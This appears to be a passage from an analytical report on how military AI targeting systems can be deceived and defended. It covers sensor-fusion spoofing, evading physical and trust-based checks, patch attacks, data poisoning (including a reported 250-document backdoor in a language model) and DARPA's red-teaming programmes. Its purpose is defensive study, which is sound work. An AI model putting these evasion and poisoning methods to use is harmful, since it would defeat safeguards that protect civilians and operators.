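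In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false cars and pedestrians into the camera images and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, and the software accepted 85.5 percent of them. They present this as a failure of fusion, but Hallyburton and colleagues list PointPillars, the detector used in the experiment, as lidar-only. The false images may therefore have contributed little. Khan and Hasan also assumed that both false signals would arrive exactly as intended. In practice, an attacker would have to aim two devices at a moving car and synchronise them to within tens of milliseconds.

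Attackers can also target the timing of sensor data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that delaying lidar data by a single frame cut one detection score by 88.5 percent, because the software combined camera images and lidar points from different moments. An attacker would probably need access to the vehicle's network or clocks to cause such a delay. The survey also describes a single object designed to deceive camera, lidar and radar together. In 2021, Cao and colleagues suggested that adding radar might make their attack harder, but warned that an object's shape can affect radar too.

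These results all come from civilian driving. The *SoK* review found that only a few of its 48 studies examined fusion and that real-world testing was limited. It left out drones because their sensors and software often differ from those of cars. A weapons chain can also combine sensors on separate aircraft and satellites, which makes it harder to deceive them all from one place. Public tests of attacks on such a combination are hard to find.

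### Voting and keeping several possibilities open

Voting relies on most sensors being right and on their errors being independent. The number of votes required determines whether the enemy can more easily hide a launcher or fake one. This table uses the three invented sensors from the Bayesian example, with independent errors.

| Detections required | Misses a launcher | Misses a launcher hidden from the camera | Accepts a false target | Accepts a dummy that fools the camera |
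| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 0.1% | 1% | 14% | 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 19% | 0.7% | 10% |
| All three | 27% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

An enemy who knows that one detection is enough will build dummies for whichever sensor is cheapest to fool. If all three sensors must agree, the enemy will instead hide launchers from whichever sensor is cheapest to evade. Requiring two of the three to agree is a reasonable compromise, but fooling the camera alone still makes the system miss almost seven times as many launchers. To do better, an enemy will look for something that affects two sensors at once.

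Zhang and colleagues considered voting too simple and proposed that the software keep a list of the objects around it, matching each new detection to an object whatever its current label. They compared this to a multi-hypothesis tracker, which keeps several explanations of the data open until the evidence favours one. Suppose that ten frames label a vehicle "launcher" six times and "cargo truck" four times, and that each label doubles the odds in its favour. If the odds start even and the frames are independent, the proposed software would put the odds of "launcher" at 2^(6−4) = 4 to 1, whereas Uber's software would have started again each time the label changed.

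This design assumes that the right explanation is on the list and that the software has not dropped it. Its main drawback is delay, because the software waits for evidence before it decides. It also needs computing power, because each ambiguous match can double the number of explanations. Ten in a row could produce 1,024, so the software has to discard the least likely ones. An attacker could therefore create enough ambiguous detections to push out the true explanation. A launcher crew might only need to delay the decision until they have fired and driven away.

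### Intervals and trust weights

Interval methods are designed for measurements such as distance. Each sensor gives a range of values that contains the true value if the sensor is working properly. If at most f of n sensors give false ranges, at least n − f ranges contain the true value. The software finds every value that lies in at least n − f ranges and reports the span from the lowest of these values to the highest.

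In an invented example, a launcher is 500 metres away and at most one of three sensors is false. The camera gives a range of 460 to 540 metres, a laser rangefinder gives 490 to 510, and a deceived radar gives 800 to 840. The true distance must lie in at least two of these ranges, and only the values from 490 to 510 do, so the false reading has no effect. An attacker who knows the method would choose a less obvious false reading. If the radar gives 530 to 570 metres, it overlaps the camera's range between 530 and 540, and the software has to report 490 to 540 to cover both overlaps. This range still contains the true distance, but it spans 50 metres instead of 20.

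The guarantee holds only if the attacker deceives no more sensors than the method assumes. If the attacker deceives two of the three sensors in the same way, the software will report the false distance and exclude the true one. A wider span of distances can also lead to a missed target, because a weapon may need a more precise position and the staff must wait for another measurement. The method can't determine whether a vehicle is a launcher or a truck, because there is no range of values between those labels.

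Weighting sensors by trust doesn't require a fixed limit on the number of false sensors. In Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, a central computer estimates how far to trust each platform (a vehicle or fixed sensor station) in a network, and each object it tracks. The computer uses lidar data to work out what each platform should have been able to detect, allowing for obstacles, and compares this with what the platform reported. A platform that misses objects in plain view, or reports objects that others with a clear view don't detect, loses trust and has less influence on the combined picture. The computer also flags or removes objects with low trust.

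Hallyburton and Pajic tested the method in a simulated city where the attacker controlled some platforms and held valid security keys. It removed 94 percent of the error the attacks caused and identified compromised platforms with nearly 90 percent accuracy. They argue that the usual scoring of tracks gives little protection against deliberate attacks, and that older methods for tolerating faulty computers assume perfect sensing. But their own design depends on an uncompromised central computer. An air force could protect a headquarters more easily than it could protect every drone, although jamming might cut the links between the headquarters and the drones.

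A platform's trust score takes time to change. In a simplified version, each platform is credited with one consistent and one inconsistent report at the start, and its trust is the share of its reports that proved consistent. After 98 more consistent reports, its trust is 99/100. An attacker who then took it over could send 98 false reports before its trust fell below a half. Hallyburton and Pajic criticise an earlier method for assuming that trustworthiness never changes, and their own method updates trust over time. Faster updating would expose the attacker sooner, but honest mistakes would also lower trust more, and a compromised platform could regain trust by sending consistent reports for a while.

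The method can also penalize the platform that is right. Suppose four drones have a clear view of a disguised launcher. Three run the same model and miss it, so the fourth, which detects it, is the one that disagrees. Spoofed satellite navigation could shift every drone's reported positions by the same amount, so the drones would still agree with each other despite being wrong. An attacker could also fake targets in places that only one drone can see, where no other platform can contradict its report.

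### Physical checks and disagreement as a warning

Physical checks rely on false objects breaking a rule that real objects obey. For example, a solid truck should block laser light and cast a shadow in the lidar data. Sun and colleagues' check uses this rule and worked well against false cars close to the sensor. But Hallyburton and colleagues found that it gave almost no protection against a false car 30 metres away, because fewer laser points reach a distant object and a real car starts to look much like a false one.

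They also made the check reject real cars as phantoms by adding false points behind them, which made it seem that light had passed through the cars. With no more than 200 false points, this worked more than 40 percent of the time on cars 50 metres away. A launcher crew could use the same method to make such a check delete a launcher that the detector had already found. Attackers can also design a deception to pass a check, as the adapted FlyTrap umbrellas did with PercepGuard.

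Treating disagreement between sensors as a warning avoids deleting anything, but working sensors disagree often enough to cause many false alarms. Cao, Jaber and colleagues found that, in driving data with no attacker involved, 16.8 percent of traffic cones and 2.9 percent of trucks were detected only by the camera. At the rate for trucks, 1,000 vehicles would produce 29 false warnings. If ten disguised launchers each added a warning, about three in four warnings would be false alarms, and objects that only the lidar detected would add more. Sensors on different platforms would also disagree whenever a vehicle had moved between a satellite's pass and a drone's.

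The crew has to check each warning, so an enemy could overload them by scattering cheap radar reflectors where there are no vehicles. A more careful enemy would keep the sensors in agreement, as Hallyburton and colleagues did by placing false lidar points behind real cars. Allowing for how often the sensors normally disagree about each type of object at each distance would reduce false alarms, but an enemy who learned those rates would know where a mismatch was least likely to attract attention.

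A warning also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a driving model that uses a camera and lidar together, or either one alone if the other's data is missing or corrupted. It is designed for bad weather and faulty equipment, where the failed sensor is often obvious. If a weapon had the same feature, an attacker could openly jam its radar so that the software relied on a camera pointed at a painted launcher.

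## Hardening, testing and retraining

If jamming leaves a weapon with only its camera, its ability to find a painted launcher depends on whether the camera's model can recognise one. Developers can try to make the model robust before it goes into service. They can also accept that some deceptions will work, and focus on detecting them and correcting the model faster than the enemy can invent new ones. People who think AI makes weapons easier to deceive doubt that hardening will ever be complete. Sceptics of that view tend to reply that defenders can retrain the model against any trick they discover.

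### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer even when someone has altered the picture. Using the same symbols as the attacker's problem, with θ for the model's weights, developers

minimise over θ the average of: the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For each training picture, the software first calculates the most damaging change within the limit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error. If calculating the change takes ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computing.

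It can also make the model worse at ordinary pictures. In the toy classifier with 10,000 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.02 lowered a launcher's score by 2, from 1.5 to −0.5. Suppose adversarial training sets the weights of the 8,000 least informative pixels to zero, which lowers the launcher's normal score to 0.9. The attacker can now lower it by only

2,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.4

so the launcher keeps its label with a score of 0.5. But a launcher half hidden by trees, which used to score 0.4 with help from the discarded pixels, may now fall below zero without any attack.

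Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the limits of this method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures that RAND also used. Their best model got 74 percent right under a standard set of attacks, while the best ordinary models get nearly all unattacked pictures right. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise the figure only slowly, to a ceiling of about 90 percent. People also got about 90 percent right, because some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels.

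A score of 74 percent is far better than the 8 percent for RAND's undefended model against a fully informed attacker, although the models and attacks differed. But the 74 percent score applies to faint changes spread over every pixel, which an enemy can't make to a real vehicle. A model trained against these changes may still fail on a bold painted pattern.

### Guarantees against small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) describes one for patches. The software masks part of the picture, runs the classifier, then moves the mask and repeats until it has completely covered each possible patch location at least once. If a patch is causing a false label, covering it restores the true label, which then disagrees with the labels from the other mask positions.

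To choose between the labels, the software adds a second mask to the picture that produced the odd result. If the first mask covers the patch, the label should stay the same wherever the second mask goes. If it doesn't, one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the label. The guarantee holds for any picture that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks.

The method correctly classified 83.9 percent of a collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 classes when there was no attack. It could guarantee the right answer for 62.1 percent of the pictures against a square patch covering no more than 2 percent of the picture. Few other defences offer such a guarantee, which holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

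For a weapon, the drawbacks are computing time and the size of the mask relative to the target. With 36 mask positions, the classifier has to run at least 36 times on each picture, which is a lot for a small drone. If a truck fills only 2 percent of the picture, a mask large enough to cover the patch can also cover the truck. Cropping tightly around the truck enlarges the patch too, so a pattern on a tenth of the truck's surface would cover far more than 2 percent of the crop. No guarantee of this kind applies to camouflage over the whole vehicle.

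### Checks on scale, novelty and movement

Zhang and colleagues recommend resizing each picture and running several models, each trained to recognise targets at a different scale. A patch that fools one model is unlikely to fool them all, and disagreement between them can prompt a human review. RAND's finding that a small change of scale removed a patch's effect supports this, but the team did not report testing the full setup. Running a picture at half, normal and double width takes 0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25 times the computing, because the number of pixels grows with the square of the width. If that is too much computing, the team suggests a single model that can identify targets at the smallest possible scale, which would force the enemy to build very large patches.

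Other software looks for inputs unlike the training examples. Braunegg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *APRICOT*, using more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. They could flag the patches effectively, even with methods that looked for anything unusual and had not been trained on patches. This is encouraging for detecting conspicuous patterns such as the stripes on Russian trucks. But the software would probably miss a good dummy launcher, which is built to look like the launchers in the training set, and it might flag a real launcher covered in snow.

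Software can also check whether an object moves as its label implies. In RAND's desert test, the satellite-trained detector often labelled the moving Jeep a building, and a rule that buildings don't move would have exposed the error. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish a launcher from a cargo truck on the same road, and there is no movement to check when the launcher is parked.

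### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who learns of a defence can design the attack to get past it, as the adapted FlyTrap umbrella did with PercepGuard. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had shown the same weakness in defences for image classifiers. Of the nine recent defences it examined, seven relied on making the attacker's gradient hard to calculate. Working around that obstacle defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

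A defence tested only against old attacks may hide the model's weakness without removing it. A fair test lets the attacker study the defence and design a new attack against it. This is a harsh standard for a weapon whose software the enemy has never seen, but the enemy could learn how the software works from a captured drone.

In one of RAND's two defensive experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested "shelved" models. Blue splits its training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and keeps the spares in reserve in case Red steals the one in use. Red would not have full knowledge of the replacement, but each model is trained on less data than a single model would be.

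| Blue's model | Red's knowledge | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model trained on all the data | Complete | 8% |
| One model trained on all the data | None | 18% |
| Three models, each trained on a third of the data | None | 10–12% |

Splitting the data costs Blue six to eight percentage points if Red has stolen nothing, and gains it only two to four if Red has. If q is the chance that Red has the model, and the spares score 11 percent, the two choices are equal when

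8q + 18(1 − q) = 11

which gives q = 0.7. Spares are therefore worth having only if theft is likely, which is also RAND's conclusion. The calculation flatters them, because it assumes that Blue discovers every theft at once.

The other experiment scrambled the pixels of each picture before the model processed it, in a way that Red would find hard to copy. Zhang and colleagues report that this made attacks much less effective however much Red knew about the model, but they give no figure. It also cut the model's accuracy by 20 percent, because image models rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which scrambling breaks up. Blue would lose that accuracy even when there was no attack. The protection also depends on keeping the scrambling method secret, but a drone that scrambles its own pictures has to carry the method on board.

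### Protecting the model and its training data

RAND advises the Pentagon to prioritize protecting model parameters and training data, but its own results only moderately support this advice. Red's attacks lowered Blue's accuracy by ten points more when Red knew everything about the model than when it knew nothing. Access to the training data alone made a difference of only two points. In a note, Zhang and colleagues call Red's advantage from such details minor and suggest weighing it against the drawbacks of secrecy.

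Concurrent Technologies Corporation and West Point are building a tool to find out which models are easiest to steal, according to ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool*. The tool will also test whether adversarial training and methods that hide details of the training data make theft harder.

A stronger reason to protect training data is that an enemy who can add to or alter it can poison it. Developers can record where each picture came from and who labelled it, store a digital fingerprint of each file to reveal later changes, and keep a separate test set that no outside supplier has handled. In the example of the dishonest contractor, a second, independent labeller would have disagreed with all 500 false labels, but checking the whole collection would have meant paying for another 100,000 labels.

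Limiting how much data any one supplier provides may not be enough. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in a language model, regardless of the model's size. That number doesn't carry over from text to pictures of vehicles, but the result is a reason not to assume that a very large dataset makes a few poisoned examples harmless.

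Testing the finished model can miss poisoning as well. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives the example of an intruder who alters the data used for retraining. The new model then does worse in one environment but still performs well on test ranges.

### From GARD to SABER

DARPA announced its GARD programme, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, in 2019. It sought defences that would work against broad classes of attack, because defences built for one attack kept failing against the next. Its most visible products were testing tools, including Armory, a platform for running attacks against defences under repeatable conditions, and the APRICOT photographs. The programme also supported IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attack and defence code. By 2024 DARPA was passing some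 of this work to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

GARD's tools let researchers compare defences fairly, but mostly on stored data. SABER, launched in March 2025, is meant to test complete military systems in the field. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) says that such tests do not yet have testing grounds, rules for certifying testers or adequate tools. Bastian, SABER's programme manager, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, sensors and data links.

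The plan consists of two exercises, each lasting nine months and including four field experiments.

| | Ground vehicle | Small helicopter-type drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Drive itself across rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Planned sensors | Camera, thermal camera, satellite navigation, lidar, radar, vegetation sensor | Camera, possibly a thermal camera |
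| What the attackers try to do | Lower its average speed | Make the mission fail |

The attackers, called a red team, can combine printed patterns, radio interference and hacking as long as the effect is on the AI, so hacking the controls to steer the vehicle directly doesn't count. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will work with different amounts of knowledge about its target and will try to poison the data used for retraining. These conditions are much closer to war than those of an experiment in which the attacker has the model's weights and edits stored pictures.

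Bastian's presentation gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ(P) × P + θ(T) × T + θ(C) × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that sum to one. The target is to raise R by 20 percent over the baseline by the third experiment in each exercise. Suppose the weights are equal, an attack cuts the vehicle's speed to 60 percent of normal, and T and C are both 0.5. R is then 1.88. If the team cuts C to 0.2, R rises to 2.31, an increase of 23 percent, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. A rising R could therefore mean that attacks are becoming more harmful or only that they are becoming cheaper. An army would need to know which, since it is more likely to face cheap attacks.

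BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The contract database BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Kitware says it will also develop protection against attacks, but DARPA told bidders that SABER assesses vulnerability and "is not interested in defense", beyond sharing feedback with the teams whose systems it attacks.

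DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results by late 2026. The timetable may be the main reason. HigherGov lists a $3.9 million SABER contract running from February 2026 to January 2028. If the programme started then, four months of preparation would put the ground-vehicle exercise between June 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise would not start until March 2027. Participants also need a secret clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication, so the public may not hear about it if SABER finds that a printed pattern can reliably stop a military drone.

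### A sentence both sides can quote

DARPA, which has perhaps the best view of the field, says that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Researchers first showed in the early 2010s that they could manipulate a model through its input, and have published thousands of papers since. Sceptics can cite DARPA's statement as confirmation of their doubts. The agency's call for proposals also says that controlled laboratory conditions may give a misleading idea of how well attacks work. It describes published success rates as an upper bound, and calls it "an open question" whether real attacks would reach it.

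The other side can cite the same sentence as a warning, because DARPA also says that the military has limited ability to test deployed systems for these weaknesses. That lack of testing could explain why few have been found. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian adds that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine different kinds of attack. The upper bound from patch experiments doesn't cover an enemy who first steals the model by hacking and then designs the patch.

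DARPA's wording is limited support for the sceptics, because it reports a lack of evidence, and most of the field tests that could provide that evidence had not begun when DARPA wrote it. RAND's Jeep test supports their view better because the team tried a physical attack outdoors. The printed patches kept the detectors from locating the Jeep correctly from heights of up to about 100 feet, but had no effect from higher up.

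### Adapting faster than the enemy

RAND compares the contest over deceiving AI with radar in the Second World War, when the side that replaced a defeated device sooner gained the advantage. It assumes that both sides will often be deceived. Zhang and colleagues divide this cycle of defeat and replacement into steps for AI.

| Step | RAND's estimate of the time needed |
| --- | --- |
| Notice that the AI is under attack | Highly variable, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts |
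| Develop a software patch, countermeasure or new tactic | Days to weeks |
| Install the software | Hours |
| Train personnel | Weeks |

Updating a model against a specific attack is reportedly often trivial once someone has found the attack. Finding it is harder, particularly when the deception hides real targets, because a missed launcher produces no alert for anyone to question.

Suppose the software discards 1,000 objects a day as harmless and five of them are disguised launchers. If analysts check 20 of the discarded objects at random, the chance of finding at least one launcher on a given day is

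1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095

so they will take about ten and a half days on average to discover the disguise. Checking 100 objects a day shortens that to about two and a half days. The extra analysts save eight days, far more than Blue could save by installing software faster. (This assumes that the analysts recognise a disguised launcher when they look at one.)

How much this helps depends on how often the enemy changes the disguise. If Blue needs 14 days to notice a new disguise and deploy a fix, and Red changes it every 30 days, the disguise works 47 percent of the time (14/30). If Blue needs only five days, the share falls to 17 percent. But if Red changes the disguise every five days, it works all the time, even against the faster Blue. RAND expects that an enemy would not keep repainting a patch the size of a football field. Repainting the stripes on a truck is much less work, so adapting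 helps Blue most against disguises that take a lot of work to change.

Hurried retraining can also bring new errors. Suppose an update helps the model find disguised launchers but also makes it start labeling 0.3 percent of civilian vehicles as launchers. If drones film 10,000 civilian vehicles a day, that creates 30 false targets a day. A test on 100 pictures of civilian vehicles would miss the problem 74 percent of the time (0.997^100 ≈ 0.74). Blue would need about 1,000 pictures to cut that chance to 5 percent. Collecting them takes time, and so does checking that the enemy hasn't planted some of the new battlefield pictures. An air force that skips both steps to save a few days may end up attacking civilian vehicles.

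Running the new model alongside the old one for a while, without letting it nominate targets, would expose some of these errors before they did harm, but it would also lengthen the update cycle. Hardening is therefore still necessary alongside adaptation, because a model that resists simple deceptions needs fewer emergency updates, which leaves more time to test each one.

### What to do when deception is suspected

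Crews need a fallback until a fix arrives. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, published in September 2026, warns that a deliberate attack can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction, and recommends recovery plans and fallback options. A good fallback works in both cases, so crews can use it before anyone knows the cause.

A surveillance drone's software can stop discarding objects and send the original pictures to analysts, which is slower but keeps the chain working. Going back to an earlier version of the model helps if the latest update was faulty or poisoned, but not if the enemy's paint fools both versions. TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* describes a design in which a device that loses its link keeps running its last approved model. This keeps a disconnected drone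 useful, but the approved model can also be fooled, and the drone then repeats the mistake with nobody able to correct it.

When an attack drone has lost its link, decisions can't be referred to an analyst, so its owner has to decide before launch what it should do if a target looks suspicious. It might continue if an operator had confirmed the target and the track was unbroken, and otherwise turn away. Turning away protects bystanders, but it also lets the enemy defeat the drone with a pattern that looks just suspicious enough to trigger the fallback. Such a pattern is probably much easier to make than one that makes a launcher look like a truck.

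SABER's published measures don't distinguish safe responses from dangerous ones. If the ground vehicle slows down because its sensors disagree, that counts as a success for the red team, even though slowing down may be the right response. A drone that abandons three strikes in ten gets the same score as one that hits the wrong vehicle three times in ten.
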